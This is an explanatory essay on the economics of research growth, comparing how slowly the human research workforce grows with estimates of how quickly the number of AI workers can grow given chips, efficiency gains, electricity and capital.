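# How AI Systems Differ from Human Researchers and Workers, and What This Means for the Growth of Output

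## What limits the growth of research done by people?

Cognitive labour is work done by thinking, such as research, programming, analysis and planning. For most of history only people did it, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of it too. A new researcher has to be born, grow up and spend years in education, whereas an AI system is produced by one large computation and can then be run on as many machines as its owner can afford. How much this difference matters depends on what limited research when only people did it. Many growth economists would say it was limited by how slowly the supply of researchers can grow.

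Compute is computing power, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in chips of a standard type. Training is the computation that produces a model, the large file of numbers at the core of an AI system. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to do work. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and many copies of the same model can run at the same time.

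A single copy of an AI system may do several people's work at one task and be useless at another, so the unit of comparison is the AI worker, meaning the amount of running AI that does as much of a given kind of work as one person would. That could be a tenth of one copy's time or fifty copies checking each other's results, and the amount can differ a good deal between kinds of work such as programming and biology.

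### A formula for the pace of discovery

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula that relates the pace of discovery to research labour and to existing knowledge. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models that include AI, take as their standard case a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant that depends only on the choice of units, it is

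dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, meaning how much the economy can produce with a given amount of labour, and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. L is the number of researchers working at the same time.

The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when simultaneous research labour rises by one per cent. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because some researchers pursue the same idea or wait for one another's results.

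The last symbol, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Existing knowledge helps new research (a better microscope speeds up a lot of biology) but also hinders it, because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. If β = 0, the help is strong enough that a fixed group of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β = 1, the two effects cancel, and the same group adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If β is greater than 1, the absolute amount added each year falls too.

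To get the long-run growth rate, divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the growth rate of technology, g:

g = L^λ / A^β

Now let the number of researchers grow at a steady rate n. The top of the fraction grows at λn a year and the bottom at βg. The growth rate can hold still only if top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires λn = βg, and so

g = λn/β

Whatever rate technology starts growing at, its growth rate moves towards λn/β over time. When technology grows faster than this, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, so growth slows. Growth speeds up in the opposite case. The return to research, λ/β, is the long-run growth of technology for each unit of growth in research effort. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) states the same result in words, that long-run growth is the degree of increasing returns times the growth rate of research effort.

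If the research workforce grows by n = 4 per cent a year and λ/β = 0.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and doubles roughly every 35 years. The workforce doubles twice in that time, so each doubling of technology takes four times as many researchers as the one before.

If the workforce stops growing, technology keeps advancing, but its growth rate falls. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, an economy that had been growing at 2 per cent a year goes on adding the same absolute amount each year. After fifty years, technology has doubled and growth has fallen to 1 per cent. Sustaining a constant growth rate requires a workforce that keeps growing, not just a large one.

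### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose instead that the number of researchers doubles overnight, then resumes its old growth of 4 per cent a year. Technological growth jumps at once. But as technology moves above its old path, ideas get harder to find sooner than they would have, and growth falls back to 2 per cent. Technology stays permanently above the old path by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is about 1.41 for λ/β = 0.5.

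Economists call this a level effect because it raises output once. A growth effect permanently raises the growth rate of output. In this formula, only a lasting change in n or λ/β produces a growth effect. If the workforce permanently grew at 8 per cent a year instead of 4, technology would permanently grow at 4 per cent a year, and the gap between its new path and its old one would widen without limit.

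A level effect can still be large, and it can take a long time to play out. How long depends on λ and β separately and not only on their ratio. The formula gives these results for a single doubling of researchers in an economy that had been growing at 2 per cent:

| | λ = 0.5, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth just after the doubling | 2.8% | 4% |
| Time until half of the extra growth is gone | about 27 years | about 10 years |
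| Growth in the long run | 2% | 2% |
| Technology in the long run, against the old path | 41% higher | 41% higher |

In both columns the economy ends up about 17 years ahead of where it would have been. In the right-hand column most of that gain comes in an early burst, which people living through it could easily mistake for a new era of growth. There is better evidence on the ratio λ/β than on λ and β separately. Trammell and Korinek point out that the best-known estimate of the ratio leaves open whether both numbers are very low or very high.

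A series of level effects can look just like faster long-run growth while it lasts. Jones argues that this has happened in the United States, where growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because people got more schooling, fewer of them were stuck in jobs that wasted their talents, and a rising share of the world's workers went into research. By his accounting, population growth contributed only around 20 per cent of US growth since 1950. The other sources are limited, because years of schooling cannot rise for ever and a barrier that kept women out of laboratories can be removed only once. He therefore expects that growth at the technological frontier could slow markedly.

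### Why the research workforce grows slowly

In the long run, then, a great deal hangs on n, and for human researchers n is small.

One limit is that births do not respond to the demand for researchers. If the value of a new vaccine doubles, people do not have more children as a result, and any extra children would take decades to become researchers. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) puts the delay at nine months of gestation plus close to two decades, or even three, before a person can do productive work, depending on the work. It also puts the average cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, in prices from around 2010. Higher pay does draw people into research from other occupations, and this can happen within a few years, but it leaves those occupations with fewer people.

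Research also loses skill when researchers retire or die. A retiring physicist takes most of what she knows with her, apart from what she has written down or taught, and her successor has to learn physics from the beginning. If a research career lasts forty years, a workforce of constant size has to replace one member in forty every year. Trammell and Korinek, using UNESCO figures, put the number of researchers in the world at about 10 million, so keeping that number constant requires around 250,000 new researchers a year, each of whom needs a long education.

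Ten million researchers is only about one person in 800, so the share of people in research could keep rising for a long time before the world ran out of recruits. Jones raises the prospect of "finding new Einsteins", the talented people whom research has missed because of underdevelopment in China and India and because of the obstacles facing women inventors. But Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that the average ability of researchers has declined as the share of the population in research has grown. The people with the most aptitude for research tend to be in it already, so if the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent, the amount of research they can do may grow by less.

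Recruitment can therefore keep n above the population growth rate for decades, even generations, but not indefinitely. Once the share of people working in research levels off, the research workforce can grow only as fast as the population.

### Ideas get harder to find

None of this would matter much if β were zero, because a fixed number of researchers could then sustain constant growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that β is above zero. It compares how fast technologies improved with how many researchers worked on them, across a range of industries, products and firms. In nearly every case, growth per researcher, which the paper calls research productivity, fell sharply while research effort rose.

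Computer chips are a clear example of research becoming harder. The density of components on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. An 18-fold increase over 45 years means that the number of researchers grew by 6 to 7 per cent a year, while productivity per researcher halved about every eleven years.

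The chip figures show that ideas got harder to find, but the return on chip research has still been very high. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the semiconductor research workforce grew only one fifth as quickly as the efficiency of chips, which implies a λ/β of about 5 if the industry did not benefit from advances made elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy as a whole is far lower, at about 0.32, as reported by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. On these estimates, a one per cent increase in research effort has produced roughly fifteen times as much long-run improvement in chips as in the economy at large.

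The economy-wide ratio, λ/β, implies that research effort must grow faster than the technology it produces. Trammell and Korinek put the growth of labour-augmenting technology in the developed world at about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. If λ/β is one third, sustaining that rate takes research effort that grows by 6 per cent a year. This figure is probably on the high side, because the one-third estimate is for total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs together), which usually grows more slowly than labour-augmenting technology. Ekerdt and Wu allow for the declining ability of recruits and get a ratio of about three fifths, which lowers the required growth to 3.3 per cent a year. If the research workforce grew only as fast as the population, at 1 per cent a year, it would sustain technological growth of 0.3 per cent a year on the first estimate and 0.6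 per cent on the second.

Bloom and colleagues take the recorded rates of progress as given and estimate how much research effort it takes to sustain them, so, as the research blog Nintil observes, their method does not test whether progress has slowed. The result does not seem to be limited to the United States, since Böing and Hünermund applied the same method abroad in 2020 and, on Nintil's account, also found that progress was taking more research effort. But if Ekerdt and Wu are right, some of the apparent increase in the difficulty of finding ideas comes from a decline in the ability of the average researcher. The two explanations have different implications for a workforce that could grow without any loss of quality.

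Some growth theorists do not accept that β is positive. Both sides start from the fact that technology in the leading economies has advanced at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, although the number of researchers has grown enormously. If β were 0 and λ were positive, growth should have sped up, so Jones and those who follow him conclude that β is positive. One rival account, as Trammell and Korinek describe it, is that λ is in effect close to zero. Past some point extra researchers add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to be done one after another. Another is that faster invention discourages investment in research, because an inventor profits from a new process only until someone else invents a better one. Under either account, the supply of researchers does not limit growth, and adding many more would speed it up only a little.

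No test has decisively settled the dispute, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022, in which Jones's kind of model fits recent data on output, productivity and research better than competing models. The longer record of world population is also relevant because it covers a period when the supply of potential inventors grew in response to technology.

### When technology produced its own researchers

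For most of history, better technology led to larger populations. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) builds a small model on that fact and tests it on population estimates that go back a million years.

The model has two parts, one about population and one about invention. In the first, which is Malthusian, land is fixed and population grows until income per person returns to the level where births and deaths balance. A better plough therefore raises income only for a while, but leaves a larger population. If labour's exponent in production is two thirds, the figure Kremer uses in his examples, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people. In the part about invention, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a rate proportional to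 the number of people alive.

The two halves form a loop in which more people have more ideas, and more ideas make it possible to feed more people. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, which makes growth much faster than exponential. An exponentially growing population always takes the same time to double, whereas in Kremer's loop each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

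The estimates that Kremer collected follow this pattern for a surprisingly long time:

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across all 37 periods in Kremer's data, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year, and population size alone accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The early figures are rough, and those before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer argues that random errors in them would make the relationship harder to detect, but Erdil and Besiroglu report a continuing debate about how reliable the early data are and how closely models of gradual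 acceleration fit them. Kremer also ran a test that does not depend on the shape of the growth curve. Among societies that had no technological contact with one another, those with more land, and therefore more people at the outset, had faster technological change afterwards. This is evidence that extra inventors add something, at least for the kind of inventing people did before modern science.

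The loop can continue even as ideas become harder to find. In the general version of the model, translated into the symbols used above, population growth is proportional to population raised to the power λ − β(1−α), where α is labour's exponent in production. With λ = 1, β = 1 and α = two thirds, the power is two thirds, so growth still speeds up, but less steeply. A positive β forces growth to settle at a constant rate when the number of researchers grows independently of technology, but not when better technology adds enough researchers to outpace the growing difficulty.

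Kremer used the historical pattern to estimate λ and β separately. Assuming productivity growth of 2 per cent and population growth of 1 per cent in the modern period, he got λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. The return to research, λ/β, is then 2, which is six times the estimate of Bloom and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from how each measures research labour, L, so an estimate of λ/β is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which measure was used. Kremer counts the whole population, which has grown slowly. Bloom and colleagues count effective researchers, whose numbers have grown much faster, so each per cent of growth in their number appears to have achieved less.

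In 1960 the engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extrapolated the same curve and announced, presumably in jest according to Kremer, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In Kremer's table, the population growth rate peaks in the decade after they wrote.

The loop broke because incomes rose. Population can grow only so fast, whatever the technology, because there is a limit to how many children people have and how many survive. As technology sped up, population eventually failed to keep pace, and income per person began to rise. Higher income leads to more surviving children when incomes are low, but to fewer children when incomes are high, because wages make a parent's time more valuable, education makes each child more expensive, and women have better-paid alternatives to raising a large family. Kremer cites evidence for both parts of this pattern, and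 once he builds it into the model, population growth rises, peaks and then declines. Extra output then no longer leads to more people, and so no longer leads to more inventors. Population growth now depends on family decisions rather than on the state of technology, and the steady-state growth rate is again λn/β.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that if long-run economic growth depends on population growth, the fastest growth an economy can sustain should be of the same order as the fastest population growth, around 3 per cent a year. They find this consistent with the historical data. They call an input accumulable if an economy can get more of it by reinvesting its output. Labour was accumulable in Kremer's Malthusian world, where more output meant more food and so more children, but it no longer is. AI labour would be accumulable, because a company can buy more of it in the form of chips and electricity.

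### Early lists of digital advantages

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) traces the idea that machine researchers might escape human limits to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued that if artificial researchers design faster computers and then run on them, each round of design takes less time than the last. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the doubling well before then. Solomonoff also considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers, which is a version of Kremer's loop in which the population grows by adding computers rather than through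 births.

In 1994, the economist Robin Hanson considered the economic effects of copying uploads, hypothetical human minds transferred into software. In Sotala's summary of the argument, employers could copy whichever mind would work for the lowest wage until they needed no more workers of that type, so copyable workers could soon dominate large parts of the economy. Their wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware that runs them. The number of workers would then depend on the amount and cost of hardware, and adding workers would not require waiting for a new generation to be schooled.

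In a 2012 survey, Sotala sorted the advantages of digital minds into four groups. Hardware advantages are faster thinking, more parallel processing and more memory. Self-improvement advantages include better algorithms, new specialised mental modules, and motivation that does not fade with boredom or fatigue. Co-operative advantages are copying, shared goals without conflicts of interest, better communication, and the transfer of skills from one mind to another. The fourth group is human handicaps that a digital mind might lack, chiefly biases in reasoning. Sotala was writing about uploads and general AI systems that did not exist, and said that nearly everything on the list depends on how fast hardware improves or how easily anyone can understand and modify such minds.

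Present AI systems may differ from human researchers in several ways. Their number can grow as fast as hardware allows, and one training run serves every copy. They can work faster than people, and without rest. Copies can share skills and information more completely than colleagues can, and people or the systems themselves can improve the model that all the copies run. These differences affect different parts of the formula. A workforce that expands with the supply of chips changes n. Better communication between copies, or less duplicated work, would raise λ. Working through the night gives a one-time increase in the labour each worker supplies, so on its own it has only a level effect, however large.

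## How fast can the number of AI workers grow?

A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and each copy includes everything the model learned in training. Kimi K2.6, a leading model that anyone can download, consists of about a trillion numbers and takes up roughly 500 gigabytes. A network connection of ten gigabits a second would send it to another data centre in about seven minutes.

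But the file does no work until a computer runs it, so the size of an AI workforce depends on hardware:

AI workers = inference compute available per day ÷ inference compute needed for one person's day of work

The owner of the chips can run more AI workers by buying more chips or by reducing the computation each worker needs, and the two gains multiply. With three times the chips and half the computation per worker, the workforce is six times as large. Most estimates divide the number of tokens the chips can produce in a day by the number a model uses to do what a person does in a day.

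### What each extra copy uses

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI works out what it takes to run the model Kimi K2.6 on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and a single read can serve many copies of the model at once. The chips also have to read each copy's own record of the text it has processed so far.

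If each copy handles a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack's total output rises with the number of copies until there are about 870. Beyond that, the rack has no spare arithmetic capacity, and each additional copy slows the others. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this limit at about 130 copies.

Tasks with long inputs take much more computing power per token of output. At the end of 2025, the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all AI computing power, could have produced about 20 billion output tokens a second on short requests. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, the same chips could have produced only about 500 million, a fortieth as many. Programming and research often require a model to process a lot of material, so an estimate of the number of AI workers based on short chats may be much too high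 for this kind of work.

### Counting the AI workers at OpenAI

The best-known count of AI workers is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in 2025. It starts from OpenAI's hardware, which press reports put at the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing chips of different types. About 44 per cent of this hardware, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, ran finished models. In practice, chips do far less arithmetic than their theoretical maximum. Epoch AI assumed that these reached 5 to 30 per cent of it, or around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

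Usage figures lead to a similar estimate. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each that is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for other companies' use of the model through its programming interface brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined both methods and reached a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a person's day of work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token's worth of human thought.

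The alternative is to count the tokens the model uses on real tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has a set of mostly software tasks and knows how long each takes a skilled person. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of work then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day are enough for 2.4 million to 24 million AI workers.

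Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR-based range, so the conversion from thinking speed seems to have widened the interval more than it raised the estimate. Much of this 750-fold spread arises because the number of tokens in a day's work depends on the kind of work. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would need if thoughts counted as tokens.

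The 7 million count as AI workers only for tasks that the models can already do, and most of their capacity is already in use. Nearly all the tokens in the usage estimate go to ChatGPT users or to companies that pay for the model, so OpenAI would have to switch off its products to put the whole workforce on research. How much inference compute AI companies use for their own research is unknown. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) listed the data that a model of AI-driven research would need and found none on this item.

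### The count based on the brain, and later counts

Before token counts became possible, a common way to estimate the number of AI workers was to divide the available compute by the computation that a human brain performs. Epoch AI also tried this, and at 10^15 operations a second for the brain, its 10^25 operations a day are enough for only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is a factor of about 70. Counting the brain's computation only during an eight-hour working day triples the number of workers and narrows the gap to a factor of about 20.

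If these estimates are right, GPT-5 does a day of METR-style work with between a sixth and a 360th of the computation that a brain performs in eight hours. Nobody knows the brain's figure well, so we may learn little about AI from this gap.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) later used the token method to estimate OpenAI's potential research workforce. They divided an assumed 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000, roughly the number of tokens that models produced on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten (2 million to 200 million). The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

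| Count | Capacity per day | Needed for a day's work | AI workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, human thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, METR tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, human brain | 10^25 operations | 8.6 × 10^19 operations | about 100,000 |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |

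The later count of 20 million is higher than the earlier count of 7 million only because it assumes about a fifth as many tokens per worker. It is based on fewer total tokens per day, so the increase does not measure a year's growth.

A better way to update the 2025 count is to keep its method and change the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year for inference. That gives about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference instead of 480,000, which would raise the median from 7 million to about 13 million if nothing else had changed. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic had 1.19 million, about two thirds of OpenAI's total, so several companies could run workforces of roughly this size.

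*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a similar division to estimate how many AI systems with minds might exist. Its intermediate estimates for 2030 range from about 60,000 to 400 million, depending on whether such minds receive 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute and whether one mind is modelled on a small language model or a whole human brain. These estimates count minds rather than workers, but they are uncertain for much the same reason as estimates of the number of AI workers.

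### Growth of 25-fold a year

Uncertainty about how many tokens one AI worker needs affects the growth rate less than the count. If every estimate of tokens per worker is ten times too low, there are a tenth as many AI workers as estimated both this year and next, so the percentage growth is the same.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the number of AI workers the world can run at a given level of performance grows about 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying the growth in physical compute available for inference, about 2.5-fold a year, by the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance, about tenfold.

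Their main evidence for the tenfold gain is the fall in the price of using AI models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. Less than three years later, a model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

They also give a theoretical argument. Training runs use about 4.5 times more compute each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three, so "effective" training compute grows more than tenfold a year. Each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. But more than half of that growth, counted in doublings, comes from larger training runs. If training runs stopped growing, this argument would support a yearly gain of about threefold instead of tenfold.

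MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a slowdown. In their moderate scenario, AI research labour grows about 12-fold a year over the next decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

The price evidence may overstate the gain, because a price per token can also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins, and neither change lets a given chip run more workers. Buyers do get more chips when chips are cheaper, but the 2.5-fold growth in compute already includes those extra chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the usual improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips at about 30 per cent a year. Removing that improvement reduces the tenfold gain to 7.7-fold and the growth of the workforce from 25-fold to about 19-fold. Correcting for any fall in margins would reduce both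 figures further.

### Is that 600 times faster than human research?

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research labour is growing at least 600 times faster than the number of human researchers, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. Their figure of 25-fold growth in AI research labour is an increase of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times 4 per cent. They get "100x" for the conservative scenario in the same way, since fivefold growth is an increase of 400 per cent.

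This method gives a different answer for every length of time. Over a month, the same two trends produce increases of 31 per cent and 0.33 per cent, a ratio of 94. Over a decade, the ratio is about 200 trillion.

Continuous growth rates avoid the problem, because their ratio is the same over any period. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. It is 3.22 for 25-fold growth and 0.0392 for 4 per cent growth, so the ratio is 82. At these rates, the AI workforce doubles every 2.6 months and the human one every 17.7 years. The formula g = λn/β also uses continuous rates, so n for such an AI workforce would be 3.2, not 24.

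MacAskill and Moorhouse's wider argument does not depend on the figure of 600. In their model, research labour has to double only about once a year for a century of technological progress to happen in a decade.

Some critics object that the comparison counts each year's hardware and software improvements for AI systems but measures human researchers only by headcount. Human researchers also get faster computers and better software, and will get help from AI. If better tools raised each person's output by 20 per cent a year, human research labour would grow by about 25 per cent a year instead of 4, and the ratio would fall from 82 to about 15.

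Defenders reply that faster computers immediately add workers to an AI workforce, whereas they give human researchers better tools. It's not obvious that a shortage of computing holds most human researchers back.

This seems a fair answer for the 25-fold figure, which holds the quality of each AI worker fixed and counts only how many the chips can run. It is weaker for the 75-fold growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible when they include better prompting, better tools and other improvements made after a model's main training. Many of those improvements make each worker more capable, and the headcount of humans leaves out such gains.

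The pace of discovery depends on the growth of human and AI research labour together, so a very small AI workforce can grow very fast at first and still make little difference to the total. Suppose AI does 0.1 per cent of research, grows 25-fold a year, and can fully replace human labour. In the first year, total research labour rises by about 6 per cent, compared with the 4 per cent it would have risen anyway. In the second year it rises by 60 per cent, and by the end of that year AI does more than a third of the work.

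### Newer figures for chips and efficiency

Estimates from 2026 suggest that the figure of 2.5-fold growth in inference compute was, if anything, slightly low. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce from a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year, accounting for memory as well as arithmetic.

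Capacity for long tasks may be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of running estimates, puts growth in capacity for agentic inference (models working through tasks with many steps) at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic capacity. Long tasks depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips, and new chips have improved in both as well as in raw arithmetic.

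The growth of new supply has slowed, though. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and might only reflect a gap between generations of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

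A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while. OpenAI's went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million the year after that, a 17-fold rise in two years. Even then, OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's supply triples. Within five years they have 80 per cent of the supply, and after that they can grow only as fast as it does. Gaining a larger share of the chips therefore raises a company's compute without permanently raising its growth rate, and it mostly moves compute between users instead of adding to the world's total.

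Efficiency is harder to update. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level are lower and vary less. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, including threefold for the main training stage and 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process. They also include a 2025 estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. None of these figures measures the fall in computation per unit of work done, which is the quantity used in the formula. A reasonable range for that fall is perhaps threefold to tenfold a year, and the upper end requires training runs to keep growing.

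| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ratio to human growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human researchers | 1.04-fold | 17.7 years | 1 |
| Chips grow 3-fold, no gain in efficiency | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 28 |
| Chips 3-fold, efficiency 3-fold | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 56 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (2.5 × 10) | 25-fold | 2.6 months | 82 |
| Chips 3.4-fold, efficiency 10-fold | 34-fold | 2.4 months | 90 |

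The ratios compare continuous growth rates. With no gain in efficiency, the AI workforce would still grow 28 times as fast as the human one, so the general conclusion holds even if efficiency gains are quite uncertain.

### Price per token and price per task

A falling price per token does not guarantee that work is getting cheaper at the same rate. The price of a completed task is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

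plus whatever it costs to check the result. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes its measure as the price per token at an equivalent level of performance. If a new model matches an old one at a tenth of the price per token but writes ten times as many tokens to get there, the measure shows a tenfold fall, while the buyer pays as much as before.

Models that reason at length before answering use a lot of tokens. The models in Chan and colleagues' source used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. GPT-5 used between 1.6 and 16 times as many for eight hours' worth of METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows how much of a fall in token prices longer reasoning could offset.

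For tasks that models can do, using them is still cheap compared with paying wages. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 for an hour-long programming task, while a software engineer would earn $50 to $100 in that hour. But tokens can become a serious expense at companies that use the best models heavily. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which is about 38% to 75% of what an engineer would earn in eight hours at the same wage. The $300 is a ceiling and may buy much more than a day's worth of human work, so it does not give a price per task.

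It is therefore unclear whether the price of a completed task has fallen as fast as the price of a token. Finding out would require yearly records of the same tasks done to the same standard. The answer may also depend on how difficult the task is. Much smaller models can now routinely do tasks that were at the limit of what models could do two years ago, so the price of those tasks has probably fallen sharply. Tasks at today's limit need the largest models, long inputs and often several attempts. The number of AI workers available for routine work can grow very fast while the number available for the hardest research grows not much faster than the hardware.

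### Chip factories, electricity and money

Demand for tokens is growing faster than the supply of hardware. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, has been growing about tenfold a year, while supply has been growing 3.4-fold. Anyone who wants a larger AI workforce is bidding against other buyers, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI expects most everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models, while those who can pay more keep access to the best ones.

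Supply can't keep up partly because a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It plans to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC's customers are still asking for more. Memory is a second constraint, and by Epoch AI's estimate it now accounts for nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Factories for either product take years to build, so new chips cannot arrive as quickly as software improvements.

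The chips also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power demand of the world's AI chips in early 2026 at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. Chips are becoming more efficient, but their number is growing faster. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled. If the total demand of AI chips also doubled every year, it would exceed 320 gigawatts after five more years, roughly 64 times what New York City uses.

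So far, builders have kept up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The research firm Artificial Analysis now ranks AI hardware by how many simultaneous agents it can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed, which is close to a direct measure of AI workers per unit of power.

Money may become the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output and 3 per cent of US output. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, this spending must more than double each year for their compute to keep quadrupling annually.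 Seven doublings from 1 per cent of world output would exceed total world output.

Spending could keep rising for longer if AI workers generated enough revenue to pay for more chips and made the economy grow much faster. That would be a version of Kremer's loop, with revenue in place of food. Otherwise, spending growth has to slow, probably within a few years.

The AI workforce would keep growing after that point. Suppose the stock of chips triples in one year and spending then stays flat, while chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective each year and none wear out. The stock would grow by 87 per cent in the next year, 60 per cent in the second and 49 per cent in the third, and its growth would then fall gradually towards 30 per cent. Even 30 per cent would be nearly seven times the growth rate of the human research workforce, without counting any gains in efficiency, and it would last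 as long as chips kept improving at this pace.

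## What is gained by training one worker and copying it?

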